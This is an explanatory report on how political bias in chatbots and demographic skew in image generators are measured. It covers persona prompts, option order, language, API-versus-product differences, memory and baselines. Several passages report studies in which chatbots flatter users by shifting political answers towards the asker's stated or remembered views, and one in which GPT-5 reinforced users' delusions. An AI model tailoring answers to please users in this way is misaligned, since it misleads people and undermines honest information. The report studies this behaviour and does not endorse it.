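Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated those 500 questions and the two quizzes, adding an opening sentence that identified the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". In total they collected 30,990 answers.

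With the Republican asker, the models were closer to Democrats on only 14% to 43% of the survey questions. Five of the six also moved into the right half of the Political Compass. GPT-5, for example, went from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2. With the Democratic asker, the models were closer to Democrats on more of the questions, between 85% and 93%.

The rightward shift was on average eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by distance. The models started close to the Democrats and had little room to move closer, so the difference does not necessarily mean that they try harder to please Republicans. Bućan and colleagues' personas likewise moved models further when the target was further away.

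The sentence is also ambiguous. A model might read "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one, in which case the experiment measures obedience rather than flattery. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly happens to some extent. They also tested prompts in which the asker said only that they were a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. Neither statement can easily be read as a request to play a part, and both produced the same pattern in a weaker form.

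There is strong evidence that answers depend on the asker's stated politics, but the evidence for the claim in the title, that ordinary audits partly measure flattery of an imagined auditor, is more indirect. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker of a question that didn't state the asker's politics, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. When they asked which option that asker wanted to hear, the models chose the one most typical of Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for an asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat and 19% for one who claimed to be a conservative Republican.

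However, a model that rates an answer as correct may also predict that the asker wants to hear it, so the 75% could be a result of the lean rather than its cause. On average, the models also placed the imagined asker near the political center rather than on the left, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

A further experiment suggests that much of the default lean would remain with a different audience. The researchers asked the models the 30 most divisive questions while posing as "an ordinary American", a retiree or a student doing homework. The average distance from Democrats was 0.26 with no stated asker, 0.29 with the ordinary American and 0.72 with the conservative Republican. Most of the small shift for the ordinary American came from GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1 moved closer to Democrats. If the lean were mainly flattery of academics, a retiree answering a mailed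 survey should have shifted the answers more.

So these models do lean left by default on these questions, but a user who professes right-wing politics can reverse the lean. Few real users state their party, though a chatbot with memory may be able to infer their politics from earlier conversations.

### The order and format of the options

The order in which a test's prompt names two political parties can reverse its result. In 2023, news outlets reported widely on a paper that had found a liberal bias in ChatGPT by comparing its answers with those it gave on behalf of the average Democrat and the average Republican. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that a critic, Colin Fraser, found that the result depended on which of the two the prompt mentioned first. When Fraser swapped them, ChatGPT agreed with the Republican most of the time. The researchers had also put all the questions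 into a single prompt, and there were strong signs that the model eventually stopped performing the task and answered every question the same way.

The order of the answer options matters too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 300 configurations that varied the language, the introduction, the wording of the instruction, whether the options came before the question, whether the labels were letters or numbers, and the order of the options. Testing every combination would have been impractical, so the researchers sampled configurations so that each variant got a fair share of the runs.

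Most of the models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average. The wording of the instruction, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position. So did letting it write a free-text answer before choosing an option, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. A single run of the quiz gives only one of these possible results, and a reader can't tell whether it is typical.

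The researchers also reconstructed the quiz's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Each economic statement therefore carries more weight, and random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale from −10 to 10. An economic score of −3 in a single run would not be unusual for a model that ignored the questions.

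Always giving the same answer distorts the score more than answering at random. The researchers calculate that a model that always picked the first option, "Strongly disagree", would score 0 on economics and 4.36 towards authoritarianism on the social scale. Törnberg and Schimmel also found the quiz unbalanced, but by their count constant disagreement should look libertarian rather than authoritarian. They classified 36 statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would drift to the right, and they found the same imbalance among the social statements. The conflict might arise because they weighted all the statements equally and the official formula does not, or one of the two calculations may contain an error. By either calculation, a model can get a political score without responding to the content of any statement.

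A tendency to favor an option because of its position or label is easy to correct. The researchers reversed the order of the options, then the order of the letters or numbers attached to them, then both, and averaged the results with those from the original version. This cancels out a tendency to pick the first option or option A, but not a tendency to agree, so testers also need statements worded in both directions.

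### The language of the question

Most of these tests use English. *Clash of Languages* covers 16 languages, 11 models and 14 topics, and uses no questionnaires. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software then compared the passages' meanings, much as in Kröger and Barkett's test, and placed the neutral ones on a line between the model's own two extremes. This shows whether the supposedly neutral text is closer to one side in Greek than in English, for example, without anyone having to define the centre.

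Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral text fell, topic for 26% and model for 12%. Someone who compares two chatbots in English could therefore miss a larger difference between English and Spanish answers from the same chatbot. The neutral text didn't fall consistently to one side in any language. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the combination of language and topic, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points for each language.

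The systematic part made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, and it was just as large when the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. They attribute it to the wording of the prompts, which is a little too strong because the ten prompts also differed in genre and in which aspect of the topic they covered. An article about cutting emissions could reasonably differ from one about another part of climate policy. Still, with this much variation, a single passage is a poor guide to a model's position.

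The differences between languages may also come from the translations. Claude translated the prompts once, and every model received the same translations. If the Greek word for a policy sounded more favourable than the English one, all 11 models might shift in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the language from that of their particular wording. The ranking of languages was similar across models, which fits either explanation.

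OpenAI says that early results from its evaluation, which it developed on US English, indicate that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. Their size and direction could still vary. For example, a chatbot might omit one side's arguments in both English and Arabic, but a different side's in each language.

### Checks that would catch these failures

None of the following checks requires access to a company's internal systems, and most of them cost only a few more API calls.

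- Run the questions with and without the tester's own formatting instructions, and publish both results. The Post's prompt more than doubled GPT-5.5's left-only share.
- Fix the rule for including questions before collecting any answers. The critic chose one afterwards, and the 11 questions it excluded had probably supplied most of GPT-5.5's left-only answers.
- Score the same answers under at least two definitions of slant. The gap between 15.8% and 72.6% came entirely from the scoring rule.
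- State who is asking, and vary it. The set should include people with no declared politics, because a test with only partisan askers can't show how much of the default lean remains.
- Reverse the order of the options and of any people or parties the prompt compares. Fraser's swap was enough to turn a liberal ChatGPT into a conservative one.
- Put imaginary respondents through the scoring, including one that answers at random, one that always agrees and one that always picks the first option. If any of them gets a clear political score, a chatbot could get the same score for the same reason.
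- Use several wordings of each question, and repeat the test in every language the claim covers, with more than one translation. *Clash of Languages* had only one translation, which is why it can't settle whether the language or the phrasing moved the answers.

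## Whether tests through the API describe the product people use

In October 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo had asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, instructing them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

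The reply suits OpenAI, but some evidence supports it. A week later, a team at Princeton University asked ChatGPT for voting advice through 160 people's own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers gave an outright recommendation. Much of the difference from Convovo's results probably comes from the wording, since Convovo's prompt forbade hedging. The rest could come from differences between the API and the ChatGPT product.

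An API call usually skips the product's system prompt, search, memory and filters. It may also bypass routing, the company's undisclosed choice of which version of the model answers a request. A slant in API answers might therefore be absent from the product. An API test that leaves out the company's system prompt also can't detect a bias that the prompt causes, which is the worse error for anyone investigating hidden instructions.

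### The same questions sent both ways

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between API and chatbot interface scores for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six covered general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, and the other three covered factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy.

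In one test, researchers sent identical prompts to the API and to the chatbot's website within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one of the two. They used newly created accounts, opened a new chat for every question and ran each prompt five times. They also switched off memory and web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search.

Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the product, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems did worse overall in the product, but the gap varied a lot. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 94% of a set of pronoun puzzles through the API and 75% in ChatGPT, while GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in ChatGPT on a sentence-completion test. The systems' ranking also often changed, and the rank correlation between API and product scores averaged only 0.52 across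 the benchmarks.

The social-bias benchmark, BBQ, describes a situation involving two people or groups and asks a question about them, with "Not enough information" as a third option. The systems averaged 93.3% correct through the API and 91.1% in the products. GPT-5.3 Instant instead improved, from 91.5% through the API to 93.9% in ChatGPT, so GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than it through the API but lower in ChatGPT. These are small differences on 200 questions, and a wrong answer doesn't always follow a stereotype, but someone using the scores to pick the less biased of the two models would choose differently depending on where they tested.

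The largest average gap was in sycophancy, which the benchmark measures with Reddit posts asking whether the poster behaved badly. Each post is paired with a rewritten version in which the poster is clearly in the wrong, and a model fails if it sides with the poster both times. The systems passed on 79% of pairs through the API and 67% in the products, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73% to 44%. If there is a similar gap on political topics, API tests may understate how readily chatbots agree with users' opinions.

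However, none of the nine benchmarks measures political slant. The study is a good reason to doubt that political results from the API carry over to the product, but it provides no estimate of the error's size or direction. Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the API and the product ran the same version of each model, so differences between versions may explain some of the gap.

### Adding a recovered prompt to the API

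A tester can add a system prompt to an API call, as the New York Times did with xAI's dated prompts. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems they tested, using prompts that had circulated publicly. If the missing system prompt is the main difference between the API and the product, adding it should have made the API's answers resemble the product's.

The prompts did not reliably change the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues report that its average size, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The 45 individual results they publish average about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, which doesn't match the reported figures but supports the same conclusion.

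The prompts changed many scores considerably, as these examples show. Higher scores are better.

| System and benchmark | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, pronoun puzzles | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
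| GPT-5.3 Instant, sentence completion | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

In the first two rows, the prompt moves the score most of the way to the product's. In the third it moves the score past the product's, and in the last two it moves the score further away. A tester with only the API could not have told which of these had happened.

The prompts worked better on BBQ. They brought four of the five systems closer to their products and reduced the average gap from about 2.5 points to 1.4, although differences this small could be partly noise. They also made the API answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the product's.

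The remaining gap may exist because the circulated texts were out of date or incomplete, as Claude's published prompt apparently is, or because other parts of the product matter more. Wang and colleagues also varied the API's settings for randomness and for how long a model reasons, and only one of 16 such comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy.

A recovered prompt is still useful for an ablation. If deleting one sentence from it changes the answers from the API, that sentence can affect that model. But the result doesn't show that the sentence has the same effect in the product, or that the product uses it at all.

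An ablation measures a difference between scores, which might plausibly carry over to the live product even if the scores themselves do not. If a filter in the product lowered every score by five points, for instance, the effect of an instruction would stay the same. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't confirm that the difference carries over, because they had no way to delete a sentence from the live product's prompt.

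### Filters on the website and in the API

Companies may also apply stricter filters to a public website than to an API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested for this in October 2025 by sending 100 sensitive statements to the web and API versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, on subjects including religion, political ideologies, hate speech, sexuality and crime. Human annotators and LLM judges decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or cautious.

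| Who judged | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. All three rows point that way, but only Claude's judgments show a large gap. Even GPT-4o's 18 to 9 split for Gemini could easily be luck, since 27 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight. The human annotators found almost no difference, and the LLM judges agreed with them little more often than expected by chance.

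A fourth method, which used software trained to recognise censored text, flagged text from ChatGPT's website far more often than text from its API (86% against 26%), but flagged text from Gemini's API more often than text from its website (89% against 78%). The test also put a short introductory instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message for the website, and models can treat the two differently.

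The study is therefore weak evidence that the websites censor more, but better evidence that the website and API versions behave differently. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were about a third longer through the API. Length alone could change the result of a test that counts how many arguments each side gets.

### Changes between one test and the next

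Even an accurate result can go out of date within weeks. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user. In October 2025 they tested the API version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour, and compared the results with those of a project that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August.

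In August, GPT-5's bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, outnumbered good ones, such as disagreeing with the user, by about ten to one. In October, the good behaviours outnumbered the bad by a similar margin, although the model's name in the API had not changed. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method might have contributed. But GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over that period, so a change to GPT-5 is the likelier explanation.

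The product can also change while the API stays the same. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim, which mainstream biology rejects, was that migration and mixing between populations erode the evolutionary benefits of genetic continuity. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About a week later they averaged 71 and barely varied. The API average was 24.8 both times.

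Between the two rounds, Musk reposted a message that cited xAI sources about an update to Grok's system prompts. The timing is consistent with the update having caused the difference in results, but xAI published no explanation, and a change of model or search settings could have had the same effect.

By February 2026 the gap had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim a score of about 75 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and about 40 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues interpreted the bare zeros as a malfunction rather than a considered judgment, because the reasoning versions of Grok on the same website gave moderate scores. Testing only through the API would have made Grok look too sceptical of the claim in November and too favourable to it in February, so no single adjustment to the API scores could have corrected both errors.

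The researchers tested only one claim, and they ran the website tests by hand, with far fewer attempts than a large API study. But similar gaps appeared in other companies' chatbots and in both directions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on its website, yet rated it 25 every time through the API.

### What memory changes for real users

Fresh accounts allow clean comparisons, but most regular users don't have one, so the Princeton team tested ChatGPT in accounts that people already used. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races and asked them about their politics, without passing the answers to ChatGPT. A browser extension then asked each person's ChatGPT the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration,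 voting advice and local election news.

Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on. Turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift of a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

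Repeating the questions controlled for randomness. Two answers without memory differ somewhat, and the difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger. The Center for Information Technology Policy describes this as more partisan slant in personalised answers. But the difference shows only that memory changes the slant, since an answer that became more neutral would also differ from the one without memory. The measured shift towards the user's own side is better evidence of bias.

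The average may hide larger effects among participants who had told ChatGPT a lot about their politics. Others had presumably told it nothing, so memory could hardly tailor political answers for them. The condition without memory still included some personal information, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location. But people who agree to install a research extension may not be typical users.

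The results are also preliminary. On November 10, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) described an earlier version, which reported that memory affected the structure of the answers, including their citations of government websites. The November 18 version found no substantial differences in sources or tone and attributed the slant to what the answers emphasised. The effect on slant could also change in the final report.

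An API test would miss the effect of ChatGPT's memory on its answers unless the tester supplied a user's history. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* had already shown that opinions planted in that memory can change the answers. The Princeton audit adds an estimate of how much real users' accumulated memories change them.

### How a tailored slant disappears from an average

A chatbot that tells each side what it wants to hear can look perfectly neutral on average. Suppose that $u_i$ is 1 for a right-leaning user and −1 for a left-leaning one, and that a chatbot's answer to user $i$ has the slant

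$$s_i = b + \delta u_i$$

Here $b$ is the slant that everyone gets and $\delta$ is the shift towards the user's own side. The average slant is $b + \delta\bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of $u_i$. With equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning users, $\bar{u}$ is zero, so the shifts cancel out in the average, however large $\delta$ is.

In an invented example, $b$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 1 on the Princeton scale. Fifty Democrats get answers that score −1 and fifty Republicans get answers that score +1. The average is 0, although all 100 people read a slanted answer. If 60 of the 100 were Democrats, the average would be −0.2, and the chatbot would seem to lean left even though it slants its answers equally towards each person's party. The Princeton team avoided both problems by comparing each person's answers with and without memory and measuring the shift towards that person's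 side.

In the abortion conversations of Timoneda's preregistered experiment, each scripted user revealed a position, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and recorded refusals separately.

GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers, so it would score exactly 5 if the tester counted refusals as neutral. Claude also looked neutral on that scoring, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

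Grok is the clearest example. With refusals scored as 5, its average fell only slightly, from 5.10 for Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3 in July. But when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but gave liberals answers slightly below the midpoint. A single score for each release would not have shown that Grok had stopped agreeing with liberals.

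All the systems, including those that mostly refused to discuss abortion, readily adapted to users' opinions on pineapple pizza. So they could tailor their answers, but did so selectively on politics. The experiment did not test the companies' system prompts, so that restraint could come from training.

Timoneda calls the tested models "deployed systems", but reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs and ran the other three locally. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the models than about ChatGPT or the Grok account on X. Its advantage over the Princeton audit is that Timoneda assigned the users' politics at random, so nothing else about the users could explain the differences. Real Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, location and the subjects they discuss with ChatGPT, and any of these may affect its answers through its memory.

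The much larger effects in Timoneda's experiment are not surprising, because the scripted users argued for their position at length just before asking about it, while a real user's political remarks may be months old. *AI Pandering* (2026) used simulated users who never stated their ideology, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

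### The access a tester would need

To isolate an instruction's effect in the live product, a tester would have to remove it from a random half of conversations and leave the model, routing, filters, search and memory unchanged. Only the company can do that at present. For outsiders to test the effect, the company would have to let them switch the instruction off in test accounts, or run the experiment itself and give them every answer.

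The tester would also need a record of how the product handled each request. It should include the exact model version, the full text of the instructions (including reminders added during the conversation), the memories and search results the model received, and any change a filter made to the answer. Without this record, an outsider couldn't rule out that the company had sent the two halves to different models, or that the deleted instruction had reappeared in another block of text.

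Testers should be able to set the memories in test accounts, so that they can try the same instruction on left-leaning, right-leaning and apolitical users. For instance, an instruction to respect the user's values might have no effect in an account with no memories but a large effect in one whose memories include many political opinions.

Testers can repeat the experiment later only if the company keeps old versions available. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so Timoneda could compare the two Groks only by using conversations saved in February. Testers also need permission to automate their questions. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the websites, and warn that the companies' terms of service may restrict this kind of research.

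Kirgis and colleagues make a more modest request for an API that matches the chat product as closely as possible. They note that OpenAI's product can redirect sensitive conversations to a different model, which researchers cannot test at scale. Such an API would let researchers measure the slant of the whole product cheaply and often. To attribute that slant to a particular instruction, they would still need a way to turn the instruction off.

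## Who appears in generated images when the request does not say

A request for "a photo of a scientist" doesn't specify the scientist's sex or race, so the image generator has to fill them in. Some critics complain that the results follow stereotypes, and others that companies force diversity into them. Both complaints are about how often people of each sex and race appear, so a single image can't settle either.

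### Counting the people in the pictures

An audit starts with neutral requests, which name no sex or race. Researchers generate many images from each one, because the person changes from image to image. People or software then label each person's apparent gender or race, and the researchers compare the totals with a baseline. The demographic skew for a group is

$$\text{skew} = p_{\text{images}} - p_{\text{baseline}}$$

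Here $p_{\text{images}}$ is the group's share of the people in the images, and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ is its share in the baseline. A negative result means the group appears too rarely by that standard.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US labour statistics as a baseline, in which women make up 48% of scientists. If 10 of 100 generated images of scientists show women, the skew is 10 − 48 = −38 percentage points. Measured against an equal split between women and men, it is −40.

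With only 100 images, the 95% interval for the share of women runs from about 5% to 17%. The skew compared with the workforce could be anywhere from −43 to −31 points, which is far too large to be luck. But the interval applies only to that request. A different wording might produce a different share, so an audit needs several wordings, just as a political test needs many questions.

The two baselines give nearly the same result for scientists, but they can give very different results for other jobs. Women hold 90% of US receptionist jobs, so if half of a generator's receptionists are women, that share matches parity but is 40 percentage points below the workforce baseline.

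### The case for each baseline

If a picture of a receptionist should look like a typical receptionist, the workforce is the obvious baseline. A generator does badly against it by exaggerating a stereotype or by erasing a real majority. But this baseline assumes that images should reflect today's workforce, and it requires statistics for the specific occupation requested. Gupta and Brown point out that their figure of 48% women for scientists covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. Ten women in 100 images would be 10 too few for physicists and 65 too few for psychologists.

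The real-world figure used for comparison also depends on the period it covers. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) uses 16.9% as the share of women among astronauts, because 61 of the 360 astronauts in NASA's history were women. The share among current astronauts may well be different.

A request for "a person" names no job, so a population is a more natural baseline, but someone has to choose which one. A set of images in which 60% of the people are white would roughly match the United States but have far too many white people to match India or the world. The world's population suits a product that people use everywhere, yet a user in Japan who asks for a family at breakfast may expect a Japanese family. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it eventually wants images to be "more localized" to the user when the request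 is vague, and that its data doesn't imply a single correct balance.

Parity, meaning an equal share for each group, requires no statistics, and its defenders can argue that pictures influence who people think can do a job. Parity is harder to apply to race, because the target depends on how many categories the researchers use. It is 25% with four categories and about 14% with seven.

The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of a result. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) audited five image generators on 151 occupations in English and German. With English requests, women made up 26% of the faces for technical and engineering jobs, 24 points below parity. But four of the five generators showed more women in these jobs than would be expected from German employment statistics. Critics could therefore cite the same images as evidence of either sexism or forced diversity.

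### What the audits have found

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later audits. Gupta and Brown report that Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew occupations according to historical stereotypes instead of current workforce figures. Luccioni and colleagues examined about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators, and found that men and white people dominated the images. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes an early audit in which women appeared in only 7% of the pictures of doctors, but the audit used 99 images from nine generators, so the figure for any one generator is based on very few pictures.

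Gupta and Brown ran a larger test on four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open family of image generators. They used five neutral prompts for each of 20 jobs and made 20 images per prompt with each generation, for 8,000 images in all. Software labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The last column of the table shows the average distance from a 50–50 split in either direction.

| Generator | Women in the images | Average skew against the workforce, 20 jobs | Same, ten historically female jobs | Average distance from parity |
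|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.7% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 29.9% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

Gupta and Brown say the generators underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average, but that range combines two columns. The average across all 20 jobs is 20 to 31 points, and the higher figures apply only to the ten historically female jobs.

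Their title is also only partly right. Stable Diffusion XL did worse than its predecessors by every measure in the table. Whether Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on version 1.5 depends on the baseline, because it came much closer to the makeup of the workforce but no closer to parity. For example, a generator that starts showing mostly women as receptionists will match the workforce better but may move further from parity.

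Stable Diffusion XL showed a smaller share of women than the actual workforce has, in both historically female and historically male jobs. Women hold about 81% of the ten historically female jobs on average, but they were 34.5% of the people in the model's images of those jobs. In the ten historically male jobs, women average about 20% of the workforce but were about 3.5% of the people shown. This looks more like a general skew toward men than an exaggeration of stereotypes, which would have produced even more female receptionists and hair stylists than there really are.

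Not every generator has that tendency. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 by sending them four requests, 400 times each, through their APIs. The requests named no job, and each ended with the word "photorealistic".

| Request | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
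| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Women made up 61.5% of the 3,200 people in total, but that average describes neither generator. About 94% of the people in one generator's images were women, compared with about 29% in the other's. The software labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white.

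OpenAI has published its own figures for earlier products. With vague requests for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 79% of the people drawn by GPT-4o's image generator were men and 67% were white. For the older DALL-E 3, the figures were 86% and 90%. OpenAI also measured variety within each request, which overall shares don't show. A generator that made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman could still draw equal numbers of men and women overall. When OpenAI repeated each request 20 times, GPT-4o produced both men and women for only 46% of the requests.

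OpenAI's more recent reports, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, contain no such figures, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the newer products are more or less skewed.

### Small changes of wording

Almost none of the people GPT Image 1.5 generated were women when the prompt used "a human being", but nearly three-quarters were when it used "someone". Few users would expect this difference, and with 400 images per wording, chance can't explain it. An auditor who had tried only "someone" would have reported that GPT favours women.

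Describing a job instead of naming it may also change who appears. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) covers 67 occupations in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the request named the job and 65.7% when it described the role. There was only one image per job and wording, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Klassert and colleagues similarly found that gender was more balanced for requests like "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", and for groups, than for "an accountant".

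Gupta and Brown conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. Across their five wordings, the share of men had an average standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. But each wording had only 20 images per job, and chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 11 points in samples that small. Chance has the most effect when the true share is near 50%, and the newest model was closer to 50% in several jobs. Reusing the same random starting points for each wording may have reduced its effect, but I would not call these results good evidence of a trend.

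When Klassert and colleagues switched their requests from English to German, the share of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% to 97%. They also report less gender bias with German requests in most job categories, but this may be an artefact of how the requests were worded. Some used feminine job titles such as *Buchhalterin*, which means a female accountant, and others used masculine ones such as *Buchhalter*, which can mean a male accountant or one of either sex. If the totals include both, the images of women produced by the feminine titles would offset the results for the masculine titles and move the average towards parity, even if the generator were no fairer.

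### Labels for people who don't exist

A generated person has no actual gender or race, so auditors can label only how the person looks. Labeling software usually offers two genders and a few racial categories, which vary by program. Klassert and colleagues used four categories: white, Black, Asian and Indian. Someone who looks Latino or Middle Eastern has to be put in one of these, quite possibly "white". Balestri's software had separate categories for both, so "white" doesn't mean the same thing in the two studies.

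Labelling errors can also create an apparent skew. Balestri cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which commercial software classified the gender of lighter-skinned men almost perfectly but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Suppose a generator draws 50 men and 50 women, and the software labels every man correctly but mistakes 30% of the women for men. The software would count 35 women, 15 points below parity. If the errors fall mainly on darker-skinned women, a generator that starts drawing more of these women could appear to be drawing more men.

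Some companies improved their software after that audit, but auditors still need to check their own tools on generated faces. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a check in which one of its two researchers labelled 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 87% to 99%. That is accurate enough to show that the generators draw too few female scientists, but not whether women make up slightly more or slightly less than half of the teachers.

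Skin tone is a poor proxy for race, although it seems more objective because software can measure it from the pixels. Lighting alone can move a face by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale, which runs from light to dark. Balestri corrected for lighting and excluded the eyes and lips, but blush and other make-up on the cheeks still affected the measurement. For the request "a person", Gemini's faces averaged 5.1 on the scale and GPT's averaged 3.5, although the software labelled nearly all the people from both generators as white.

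Balestri reports that women had darker measured skin than men and suggests that make-up partly explains this. The averages for GPT don't show that pattern. Its lightest faces on the Monk scale came from "someone", the request that produced the most women. Since Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men, some of the difference between the sexes may be a difference between the two generators.

### What voters notice and what counts miss

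Klassert and colleagues also asked visitors to a public website to compare up to four images from each of two generators for bias, image quality and fit to the request. The 459 comparisons produced 1,377 votes, a third of them on bias. DALL-E 3 did best on bias overall, which matches the counts, where it had the most even mix of genders and races.

Midjourney came first among English-language voters, although about 70% of its faces were white and most were male. The researchers contrast this ranking with their statistics, but Midjourney and DALL-E 3 were effectively tied, since Midjourney's lead of 11 rating points corresponds to winning about 52% of direct comparisons. In German, DALL-E 3 led the runner-up by 196 points, which corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons.

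Four pictures are also too few to judge a distribution, since a generator that draws men and women equally often will produce four people of the same gender one time in eight. The researchers defined bias relative to "existing societal expectations", so some voters may have favored pictures that matched a stereotype.

Counting how often men and women appear can miss differences in how they are shown. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) requested images of a man and a woman in the same job, starting each pair from the same random noise. The images tended to show the men working and the women posing for the camera. A count would not have revealed this difference, because every picture showed the gender requested.

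*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* by Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) is the broadest recent audit, covering 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. It does not give default proportions for gender or race. Most of its requests named both a sex and a race or nationality, and it reports no gender or racial mix for those that left one out.

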